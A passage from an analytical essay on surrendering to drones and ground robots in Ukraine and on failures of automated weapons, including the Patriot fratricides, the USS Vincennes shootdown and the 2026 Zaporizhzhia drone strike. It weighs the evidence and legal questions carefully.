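Decisions not to shoot are recorded even less often. Investigators spent months on the man the corporal shot, but the published accounts contain almost nothing about why two other Marines, who had raised their rifles at the man under the blanket, did not fire. An army opens an inquiry when somebody dies who should not have, not when a sergeant waits three seconds and sees that the object is a telephone. A collection of inquiries will therefore make soldiers look worse than they are, but undiscovered misjudgments make them look better, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

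Prisoner counts give a partial correction, because each prisoner is an enemy whom somebody could have shot but did not. Barry died in confusion over a white flag at Goose Green, but the battle ended with about a thousand Argentine prisoners, and coalition forces took tens of thousands of Iraqis prisoner in 1991. Most of those men surrendered in groups, often after negotiation or when the fighting had died down, which is far easier to recognise than one man dropping his rifle while his squad keeps firing. The counts also leave out men shot while surrendering, whom reports would normally list as enemies killed in action.

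## Surrender to drones and ground robots in Ukraine

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship Missouri shelled Iraqi positions on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait. Its gunners tracked where the shells fell with a Pioneer, a small, unarmed propeller drone with a camera. Soon afterwards another battleship, the Wisconsin, flew its own Pioneer low over the island. The Iraqis had learned that the sound of the engine meant more shells, and they waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets at the drone. According to the U.S. Navy's *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*, the drone's crew called the ship's captain and asked, "Sir, they want to surrender, what should I do with them?"

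Nobody had planned for a surrender to a drone. The Iraqis could not know whether anyone was watching, and the drone could not reply, land or take prisoners. Ground troops later landed on the island and captured them, according to *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023). Parts of the story are doubtful. The same paper credits the Missouri's drone, not the Wisconsin's, and the military writer William Arkin calls the whole anecdote "completely debunked" in a blog post, *Drone of the Day*, but leaves his reasons to his book *Unmanned*. The Navy says people on the ground tried to signal to the Pioneers of every unit that flew them, so crews probably faced the problem more than once even if the famous case is embellished.

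*The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), by William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, two American officers who teach military law, explains that the legal difficulty was custody. The US military interprets the law to mean that an offer of surrender takes effect only if the enemy can feasibly accept it. Some lawyers conclude that ground troops can never surrender to an aircraft, because its crew cannot take them prisoner. The lawyer who advised the Apache crew in Iraq in 2007 evidently agreed. On that view, a drone may lawfully keep attacking a soldier who tries to surrender to it.

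### From an accident to an instruction

Ukraine's solution also began by accident. In November 2022 a video appeared of a Russian soldier surrendering to a Ukrainian drone in the Donbas. Petro Yatsenko, a spokesman for the Ukrainian headquarters that deals with prisoners of war, said nobody had planned it. According to Deccan Herald's *Surrender to a drone*, the military decided to build on the idea because the surrender had succeeded when so much could have gone wrong. By 13 December the General Staff had published a step-by-step video in Russian on how to surrender to a drone, Balachuk (2022) reports in *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones*.

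The soldier first contacts a state project called "I Want to Live" by telephone or on Telegram. Staff record his details, pass them to military units, and give him a place and a time. He has to be punctual because a small drone cannot stay in the air for long. When a quadcopter appears, he keeps it in sight and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to show that he has seen the soldier, then flies it slowly towards the Ukrainian lines. The soldier follows until he meets Ukrainian troops, who take him prisoner. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence instructs him to wait for another drone and follow it if the battery runs out on the way.

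These steps provide most of what the Iraqis on Faylaka lacked. The operator replies by moving the drone up and down, and troops at the end of the route take the surrendering soldier into custody. The early contact probably matters most, because the operator no longer has to judge a stranger's intent from a gesture alone. He expects a particular man at a particular spot, whereas the soldiers in Shejaiya expected only fighters when they saw a white cloth. A Russian could still arrange a meeting as a trap, but he can harm only the drone until he reaches the soldiers waiting for him.

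People on both sides could therefore learn one drone crew's improvisation from a video. Later guidance was broader. Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation, published *Guidelines & Key Issues* (2025) for Ukraine's forces. It recommends that units use their drones, where feasible, to pass on instructions for a safe surrender, and make every effort not to attack anyone who has expressed an intention to give up. This includes a soldier who decides to surrender, without prior arrangement, when the drone is already above him. The guidelines also tell crews to cancel or suspend an attack if they have any doubt about the target's status. They are recommendations, and nobody has shown how often crews follow them.

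The published numbers are weak evidence of how well the procedure works. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 1.2 million enquiries to the project in its first months, while the project's spokesman reported just over 4,000 requests to surrender by January 2023. In April 2024 Ukraine's military intelligence said that Russians surrendered through the project every other day on average, though not necessarily to a drone (Burlakova, 2024, *Ukraine's Main Intelligence Directorate*). The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that more than 100 Russians laid down their weapons in the winter of 2026 thanks to drone units (Khomenko, 2026, *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter*).

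None of these figures includes soldiers who died trying to surrender. Some of the danger to those surrendering comes from their own side. A group came under Russian fire while Ukrainian forces were bringing them out of Kupiansk, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Soldiers Surrender to Ukrainian Forces in Kupiansk*. In another case reported by Khomenko, five Russians surrendered after hearing an appeal from a drone's loudspeaker, and Russian commanders reportedly shot at one of their own men as he tried to surrender.

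### When the surrender counts

Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte argue that a Russian soldier who appears at the meeting point, raises his hands and follows the drone has already surrendered, before any Ukrainian soldier touches him. They compare the operator to an infantryman sent alone to meet a group of enemy soldiers and lead them back. Few people would deny that the group had surrendered to him. The drone does not need a weapon either, since twenty soldiers can surrender to an unarmed medic.

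A soldier who falls into the enemy's power becomes a prisoner of war. His captors may not attack him, and they must feed, clothe and care for him. If a soldier falls into Ukraine's power by following its drone, Ukraine may owe all this to a wounded man whom no Ukrainian can reach. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask whether Ukraine would have to drop him shelter or send medics, and how the drone's unit would tell other Ukrainian units not to shoot him.

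A drone crew can accept a surrender much as an infantryman can, but it cannot look after the prisoner in the same way. The infantryman could bandage the wounded man, and comrades who saw them walking together would understand that he had surrendered. Another drone crew watching the same field might see only a Russian moving towards Ukrainian lines. An order to hold fire might not reach that crew, just as the order in Shejaiya did not reach two soldiers in the same battalion as the man who gave it.

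### Robots on the ground

Ukraine has also reported surrenders to armed ground robots. In the best-documented case, the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced in July 2025 that it had used only machines to capture a fortified position in the Kharkiv region that Ukrainian infantry had failed to take. According to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, an explosive drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines struck the entrance to a dugout. The dugout partly survived, and the operators received an order to hit it again. As another robot approached, two Russians held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. The Ukrainians flew a small camera drone down and beckoned with it. The Russians followed it and lay down on the ground, and infantry then moved in.

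The operators had an order to strike but spared the men when the situation changed while the robot was on its way. This was adaptive judgment by people at a distance, although the account does not make clear whether an operator or a commander called off the blast. The story and the video, which shows the first explosions and the sign, both came from the brigade, which had reason to present the operation well. One operator's remark that "not a single shot was fired" leaves out more than 20 kilograms of explosive. But the video supports the central claim that the Russians signalled and survived.

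Evidence for the later cases is thinner. The Ukrainian company DevDroid reported that three Russians surrendered in January 2026 to its Droid TW-7.62, an armed ground robot that the same brigade was operating near Lyman. Soldiers were controlling the robot, so one of them presumably decided to hold fire, but Khomenko's report of the company's claim does not describe that decision. DevDroid's head of research has also said that Russians have surrendered to its robots "multiple times", according to the trade blog DroneXL. The company has an interest in promoting such stories, and this claim includes no dates or places.

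In March 2026 a training officer in Ukraine's 131st Separate Reconnaissance Battalion described Russians near Huliaipole who surrendered after hearing a machine gun close by, not knowing it was mounted on a robot. Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* quotes him as saying that Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot covered the men with their weapons and took them prisoner. Those soldiers clearly chose not to shoot, but the officer did not say who controlled the robot's gun or when it stopped firing. If the account is right, it poses a problem for any scheme that relies on special signals for surrendering to machines, because people who think they are facing soldiers will use the signs that soldiers understand.

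In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that uncrewed systems had taken an enemy position by themselves "for the first time in the history of this war", and that its defenders had surrendered. He did not identify the operation. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests an attack north of Kharkiv in December 2025, but the Wall Street Journal reported that the Ukrainians who entered that position found corpses, and did not mention a surrender. The July 2025 capture would fit his description better, but it was already nine months old when he spoke. DroneXL notes that no independent verification is available. It is impossible to tell who held fire without knowing which operation he meant.

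There is little reason to think that any of these machines made its own decisions. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that people still steer most ground robots by radio or fibre-optic cable, and that the robots' autonomous abilities tend to be limited to narrow tasks such as highlighting enemy positions. The cases are evidence of how people act when they can watch an enemy without being in his line of fire. The Ukrainians also had a motive to spare enemy soldiers, since Ukraine exchanges prisoners for its own captured troops. The training officer's battalion celebrates every capture for that reason.

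### Operators who attack anyway

Distance and a clear view of the target do not ensure that a drone operator will show mercy. In Kherson, a city that Russian drones can reach from across the Dnipro river, operators have hunted civilians in the streets. Articles of War's *Terrorizing Civilians and the Law of Armed Conflict* treats the attacks as clear violations of the ban on targeting civilians and considers whether they are also unlawful as terror. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone killings of civilians in the Kherson region were murder as a crime against humanity. The drones carry live cameras, so a long series of such attacks is hard to explain as mistakes. More accurate target recognition would not have helped the victims, because misidentification was not the problem.

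Attacks on wounded soldiers are harder to judge from video. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) cites a human-operated drone that dropped grenades on an apparently injured soldier in Ukraine. Whether the law protected him depends on whether he could still fight, which may not be clear from a short clip that a military unit has selected and edited. The drone operator usually saw more than the public does, and had less excuse for acting hastily than a soldier fighting at close range.

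Remote control therefore removes some causes of error, above all the operator's fear for their own life, but it does not change the operator's intentions. The Ukrainians who saw the cardboard sign and the Russians who chased civilians in Kherson had similar equipment. Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly point out that a machine with a fixed rule against attacking civilians would not hunt them for sport, but a government that orders or tolerates such attacks would also write the machine's rules.

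### What a machine would have to do

The Ukrainian procedure would suit a machine better than most surrenders. Sparrow expected machines to have trouble reading intentions, and an arranged meeting makes much of that unnecessary. Software watching an agreed spot at an agreed time would mainly need to detect a man with raised hands and lead him away. The Russians with the cardboard had arranged nothing, but operators could read what they had written. A good vision-language model could probably read it too, if its camera caught the words in time, but a small detector that can only label soldiers would have continued the attack.

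The procedure also works because somebody knows who is coming. The ICRC (2026) stresses that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know this. A unit could still keep such a weapon away from an arranged meeting point and the route to it, but not from a dugout where two men decide on the spot to give up.

Geneva Call recommends that autonomous systems return, shut down or neutralise themselves if they lose contact with their operators, which would protect anyone who surrenders after the link fails. But developers have a strong incentive to build drones that continue their attack when jammed, because, according to DroneXL, Russian jamming brings down about 90 per cent of Ukraine's explosive drones before impact.

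### Beacons and tags

If machines struggle to recognize people's gestures, people could carry something easier to recognize. Hinck and colleagues, most of them at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, began with a scheme in which a hospital would send out a radar signal. An approaching weapon would locate the signal's source, check the position against a database of protected sites, and exchange a radio signal with a tag on the building. If everything matched, it would break off the attack. If it couldn't reach the database, it could send a query to a person.

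A soldier cannot carry a radar transmitter, so one proposal for people on foot is to attach the tags to weapons instead. A machine would treat anyone without a tagged weapon as protected. Unlike a surrender beacon, this would require no equipment from civilians, who would be safe by default. A soldier could surrender by throwing his rifle away and moving clear of it. But every weapons manufacturer would have to fit the tags, and armies would have to add them to every existing rifle. An army could also gain an advantage by removing the tags, because the enemy's machines would then treat its soldiers as protected.

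Relying on the tags would also endanger some people who surrender correctly. The Ukrainian guide Dovidka.info's *How a Russian Soldier Can Surrender* tells men whom Russia has conscripted from the occupied territories to take out the magazine, hang the weapon over the left shoulder with the barrel down, and raise their empty hands and a white cloth. A Ukrainian sentry would recognise this as surrender, but a machine that looked for tags would detect a man carrying a rifle.

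A beacon that a soldier switches on to surrender avoids that mistake, and Sparrow thinks aircraft, ships and tanks could plausibly carry one. But he notes that it solves the problem only if it replaces every other way of surrendering to a machine. If raised hands still count, the weapon must still recognise them, and if they don't, a soldier whose beacon has broken cannot surrender to it at all. Sparrow leaves open whether that would be acceptable, since some attempts to surrender will always fail and a designer might have done enough by providing a signal that works. That defence looks weak under Article 41, which does not require any equipment, so states would have to reduce the protection people already have to make the weapon lawful.

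States could instead treat a beacon as an additional signal, which would save some people without removing protection from those who don't carry one. *HF SIGNAL 01* (2025), a proposal from a small campaign group called the Human Flag Association, combines visual, thermal, audio and digital cues, and would require a weapon to pause once it had detected and verified them. Pausing is sensible because it gives a person time to look. It helps less when the weapon has no link to an operator, and it doesn't help someone who raises his hands but has never heard of the signal.

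Beacons could also be misused. *A next generation protective emblem*, the later journal version of the German proposal, considers encryption and authentication to prevent this. These can show that a signal comes from a genuine device, but a soldier who intends to keep fighting can still activate one, so beacons would be as open to feigned surrender as raised hands are. A record of each activation would at least make the deception easier to prove afterwards than a false surrender with raised hands that nobody filmed.

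A beacon might also endanger soldiers who use it to surrender in good faith. Anyone with a suitable receiver, including their own commanders, could detect the signal and perhaps locate its source. A piece of cardboard that only the drone can see may be safer for a Russian soldier whose officers may shoot him for surrendering.

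## Autonomous and automated weapons in combat

When soldiers surrendered to robots in Ukraine, people watched through the cameras and apparently decided to hold fire. Other weapons leave more of that decision to software. Of these weapons, armies have the longest experience with air defences that follow fixed rules, and several of the worst mistakes led to official inquiries with access to recorded data.

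### Patriot and the returning aircraft

The US Army has used the Patriot system against aircraft and missiles since the early 1980s. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software categorizes each one by comparing its flight path and other features with stored criteria. The crew see the result as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. Friendly aircraft carry an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) device, which automatically answers a coded radio query from the battery.

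In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The battery queried the object and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

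The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry and lists many contributory causes. The Patriot system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, most likely through a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. A procedure existed for flying home with a broken IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew theirs was broken.

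Neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a failed IFF answers a query. The software counted the Tornado's missing reply towards classifying it as a missile, and the crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had also not received the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

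If the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Heller's point that a machine can wait because it risks only itself does not apply here, since the crew believed a missile was aimed at them and had been trained to engage early and trust the system.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory study, reports that this time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the loss of the Tornado. When the supposed missile appeared, headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the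 launchers were ready. If Scharre is right, the precaution was meant to give people more time but failed because the order to ready the launchers also caused them to fire.

### One flight in twenty thousand

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

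Two wrongful shootings in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about one in 20,000, which would be excellent in almost any test. The rate per observation was lower still, since the Board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Yet US units made only eleven Patriot engagements in the war, so the two shootings were 18 per cent of them. The arithmetic is similar for the cars at the Iraqi checkpoints.

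The Board found that Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and repairs to the encrypted IFF, which had already performed poorly in many exercises. It also noted that an American pilot had mistaken a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, so people as well as software were misidentifying friendly forces.

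Hawley traces the Patriot shootings to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The crews practised drills until they performed them well, and they and their commanders took this as proof that they were ready for combat. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of everything in the air.

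Operators who never see the system fail in training have no reason to question an icon on its display. The Board's full report is classified, but Hawley quotes its recommendation that crews train on confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises". Such training is essentially practice in adaptive judgment, and the Army had not been giving crews enough of it.

Patriot had also failed by not firing. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. Congress's auditors blamed a software fault in the battery's control computer, in a 1992 report that The Register (2004) quotes. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by a stored value of 0.1. Binary numbers cannot represent 0.1 exactly, so the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours of continuous running, the computer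 had counted 3.6 million tenths, and its clock was off by

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

When a Scud was fired at Dhahran in February 1991, the Patriot battery there had been running for about 100 hours, and its clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the software searched for the missile in the wrong part of the sky, found nothing and dropped the track. Patriot's designers had expected armies to move the batteries every few hours, and the error is negligible over such a short period. A fixed program can therefore fail silently when it is used in conditions its designers didn't expect, a problem very like distribution shift. The program's instructions had always been open to inspection, and corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

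### The airliner that was climbing

Giving operators more control does not always help. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The ship's Aegis system, a radar and weapons computer, tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

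The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the mistake from data recorded by Aegis. An operator checking the aircraft's IFF reported a military code. He had probably left his equipment set to the area around the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. After word spread through the control room that the aircraft was an F-14, crew members reported that it was descending and gaining speed, as an attacker would, but the recordings showed it climbing steadily. Captain William Rogers had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

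Fogarty concluded that stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit their expectations may have played a major role. The Dutch police officers in the plastic-bullet experiment made a similar error with much less at stake. The displays also made it hard to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The large screens showed its position but not its altitude, which appeared as a number on a small separate readout, so an operator had to remember one number and compare it with the next.

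Unlike the Patriot crew, which trusted faulty software, the Vincennes crew misread correct output. A few lines of code comparing successive altitudes would have contradicted the report that the airliner was descending, and would have worked as reliably under fire as in port. A rule that automatically spared climbing aircraft would be dangerous, however, because an enemy pilot could learn it and climb before attacking. The comparison would have served best as a warning to the captain, who could then have asked why his crew's report didn't match the computer's data.

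### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

There are few inquiries into weapons that use machine learning, and the evidence comes from wreckage, officials and manufacturers. The best-documented case took place on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. A Molniya, a small mass-produced Russian drone, dived towards a petrol station, hit a building beside it and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Bubynets had tried to run as the drone came towards her, and she died after reaching hospital.

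Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage concluded that no person was steering the drone, according to a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Operators had sent it to that petrol station, and onboard software then chose what to hit. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of them transmitting radio signals. Molniyas recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. It costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but resellers do, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). The computer's contents were not encrypted, so the experts could read its stored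 pictures of the terrain and the code listing the kinds of object it should attack, which included propane tanks.

This evidence varies in strength. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that a missing antenna alone proves little, because a drone can also fly a programmed route. The group's silence has the same explanation. Even the camera and terrain pictures would fit a drone that only uses them to navigate. The claim that software chose the target therefore rests on the code, which Ukrainian experts have described but outsiders have not publicly checked.

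Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two Molniyas that had failed to explode in other attacks, and Nvidia confirmed that they were its product. But Meduza notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing Russian weapons of this kind, but its account is detailed and consistent with the hardware, and is probably right. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting. Rzeczpospolita reports her judgment as conditional on the findings holding up.

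People, not software, chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and as in Kherson, better recognition software could not have corrected that choice. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its use makes an effective contribution to military action. Local officials say that Russian tests in the area have aimed at petrol pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites. If the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have hit a propane tank, possibly with worse results.

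Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall, and exploded near people sheltering below. The deaths there came from a navigation failure, and the software may still have recognised a tank correctly. A human pilot watching the video might have steered round the building, though pilots also crash drones into obstacles.

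The code listed things to attack, but no published description mentions a check for people nearby or anything else that should make the drone turn away. Bubynets may have been in view of the camera as she ran, but a system built only to find tanks would have treated her as background. Without a radio link, nobody could call off the attack after seeing her, so nobody could carry out the legal duty to cancel an attack when circumstances change.

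Before launch, whoever sent the drone could have expected people to be at a city petrol station, so the strike is weaker evidence about how machines handle surprises than the phrase "fully autonomous" in the headlines suggests. It better shows what happens when a weapon's builders fail to account for a danger that anyone could predict. According to Rzeczpospolita, supporters of military AI argue that an autonomous drone, unlike an artillery shell, can reassess the scene just before impact. The drone over Zaporizhzhia had a camera and a computer, but apparently no instructions to use them for that purpose.

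### Plastic sheets around the tanks

People in Zaporizhzhia have hung roughly 240 miles of netting over roads to defend against drones, according to Tom's Hardware, and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. If developers trained the software on pictures of bare tanks with smooth, rounded outlines, this deliberate distribution shift may keep it from identifying a tank behind tilted plastic as a target.

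Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told The New York Times that the developers had trained the system in virtual reality. This suggests that it learned at least partly from simulated scenes, which could make the sheets more effective, since a simulation contains only what its builders put in. But Russian developers could add sheets to the simulation, much as Li and colleagues recovered accuracy by training a model on their stickers. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, expects the developers to find and correct the errors.

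Nobody has published a count of drones that flew past covered tanks, so it is unclear whether the sheets work. They might also divert a drone to a worse target, because a recogniser that no longer detects the tank could select another object that looks more like one. People beside that object would have had no reason to expect an attack. Netting has the advantage of stopping a drone regardless of what its software has recognised.

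### Other claims of machines choosing targets

Russia began AI-guided test flights of the Molniya drone in May 2026, after months of trials in which another drone, the V2U, picked its own targets. The V2U has been in combat since February 2025, and Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer inside one in June 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. There are no public figures on how many V2Us found a target or what they hit.

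Problems can also arise after a person has chosen the target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, an older Russian drone, locked on to an armoured vehicle and then turned away at the last minute. A drone that turns away from its approved target may crash harmlessly or hit something the operator never looked at. The institute reports that the Russian and Ukrainian armies both ran into such difficulties and turned to mass-producing drones controlled through fibre-optic cables. The enemy cannot jam a cable, so the operator keeps control to the end without autonomous guidance.

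Ukraine may have been the first country to use autonomous weapons against people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown in "Terminator mode" in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the contested town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of that year. The drones cut their radio links, searched an area and attacked what they found. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." He added that his company had not repeated the trial.

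Nobody saw what happened inside the kill zone, because the drones sent back no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that piloted drones flew over afterwards and that the team concluded the attack had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck. A later flight cannot show whether a dead soldier had dropped his rifle or was already wounded when the quadcopter reached him. It may not even show which weapon killed him, because artillery and other drones were also in use there.

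The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. The only named source is a drone maker, and a story about drones that kill everything in an area may appeal to some of his customers. However, the admission could damage Ukraine, which officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets on their own. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* supports the official position as a description of normal practice. It found that AI in Ukrainian drones mostly helps with tasks such as recognising targets, tracking them and making the final approach, and that the systems typically do not carry out the whole process from search to attack. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently left office as defence minister, told The New York Times in 2026 that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied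 Crimea. He said the tests had killed no civilians, which is more plausible for a strike on a fuel depot than on a village, but he too offered no published records.

An earlier claim from Libya became famous on even weaker evidence. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts described fighting near Tripoli in 2020, when forces loyal to the Libyan government drove back those of General Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish quadcopter, hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

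Many news reports described this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that the ones in Libya had attacked without a person in control. STM, the manufacturer, said that the drone attacks only on an operator's command. The Kargu-2 can also fly under remote control, and its wreckage looks the same whether a person or the software chose the target. The claim could be true, but the public evidence is too weak to establish how the drone behaved, let alone how it responded to retreating soldiers who wanted to surrender.

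### Target lists in the war with Iran

Software can also influence an attack without controlling a weapon. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, the American military used Maven, the system that had trouble with snow, to help generate and rank targets. By then it was running Anthropic's Claude model, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. People still approved the strikes. The commentary cites a widely quoted pace of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, or about 86 seconds for each decision.

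That figure somewhat exaggerates the haste because it assumes that one person makes all the decisions in turn. Fifty teams working at once would each have over an hour for every strike, and planners may have prepared many targets months earlier. The commentary's other concern is more serious. Software that ranks targets influences which options a commander considers, and the commander cannot question why a target is missing from the list or easily find out why another came first.

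No public inquiry into a strike in that war appears to have blamed an AI-supported target list, but the software may still have contributed to mistaken strikes. Reports attributed the strike on the school in Minab to outdated intelligence, but published accounts do not establish whether the building was processed in Maven beforehand. If it was, the software might have repeated an old error or ranked the building higher as a target, without introducing a new error. The same mistake could also have happened without the software.

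Investigators were able to reconstruct the human reasoning behind the 2021 American drone strike in Kabul. Analysts had followed a white car for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb attack, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The investigators established what the analysts had seen and assumed, and concluded that the analysts had mistaken innocent acts for confirmation of their suspicion. The War on the Rocks commentary warns that such a reconstruction would be impossible if a system nominated targets through a process nobody could follow. Analysts do not always know why they suspected someone either, but investigators can interview them and compare their answers with the video.

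### Engagements that nobody has counted

Patriot's error rate in 2003 can be calculated from published figures, either per engagement or per friendly flight. No army has published equivalent figures for the V2U, the Molniya or the Ukrainian quadcopters. The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia might have resulted from ten autonomous flights or a thousand, and the error rates would differ a hundredfold. Nobody has also published how often such drones found nothing, attacked the wrong object or turned away from a person.

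The cases that become public are a skewed sample. Investigators learn most from drones that fail to explode, because a working warhead destroys the computer. Journalists hear about a strike when civilians die in a city, but much less often when an autonomous drone hits a truck in a forest or an empty field. Manufacturers announce successes to promote sales. Nobody can correct for this skew without knowing how many flights the sample leaves out.

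Logs would help investigators more than wreckage. Fogarty could show that Flight 655 was climbing because Aegis had recorded it, and the British inquiry used the Tornado's data recorder. When a drone without a transmitter explodes, anything its camera recorded is destroyed. Small Wars Journal warns that attacks of this kind may leave neither operator logs nor video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. Developers lose evidence too. Russia can learn from Ukrainian news reports that the Molniya hit a wall, but it cannot replay the drone's last seconds to see what the software had recognised. Designers could have a drone send a short burst of images just before impact, but this would reintroduce a radio signal that the enemy might detect or jam.

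The largest gap in the evidence concerns surrender. There appears to be no documented case of an autonomous weapon encountering someone trying to surrender, whether or not it fired. Such an encounter may well have happened, near Chasiv Yar or elsewhere, and gone unrecorded. Humans controlled the machines in the Ukrainian captures, so those cases don't show what software would have done.

Even a careful army would need to observe many surrenders to learn how reliably a weapon recognises them. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails to recognise fewer than one in a hundred, testers would have to watch it handle about 300 in a row without a miss, because a weapon that missed one in a hundred would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing so (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Ukraine's drone units reported only about a third as many surrenders for the whole winter of 2026. Testers could stage the rest,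 but role players would surrender only as instructed, as they do in soldiers' training.
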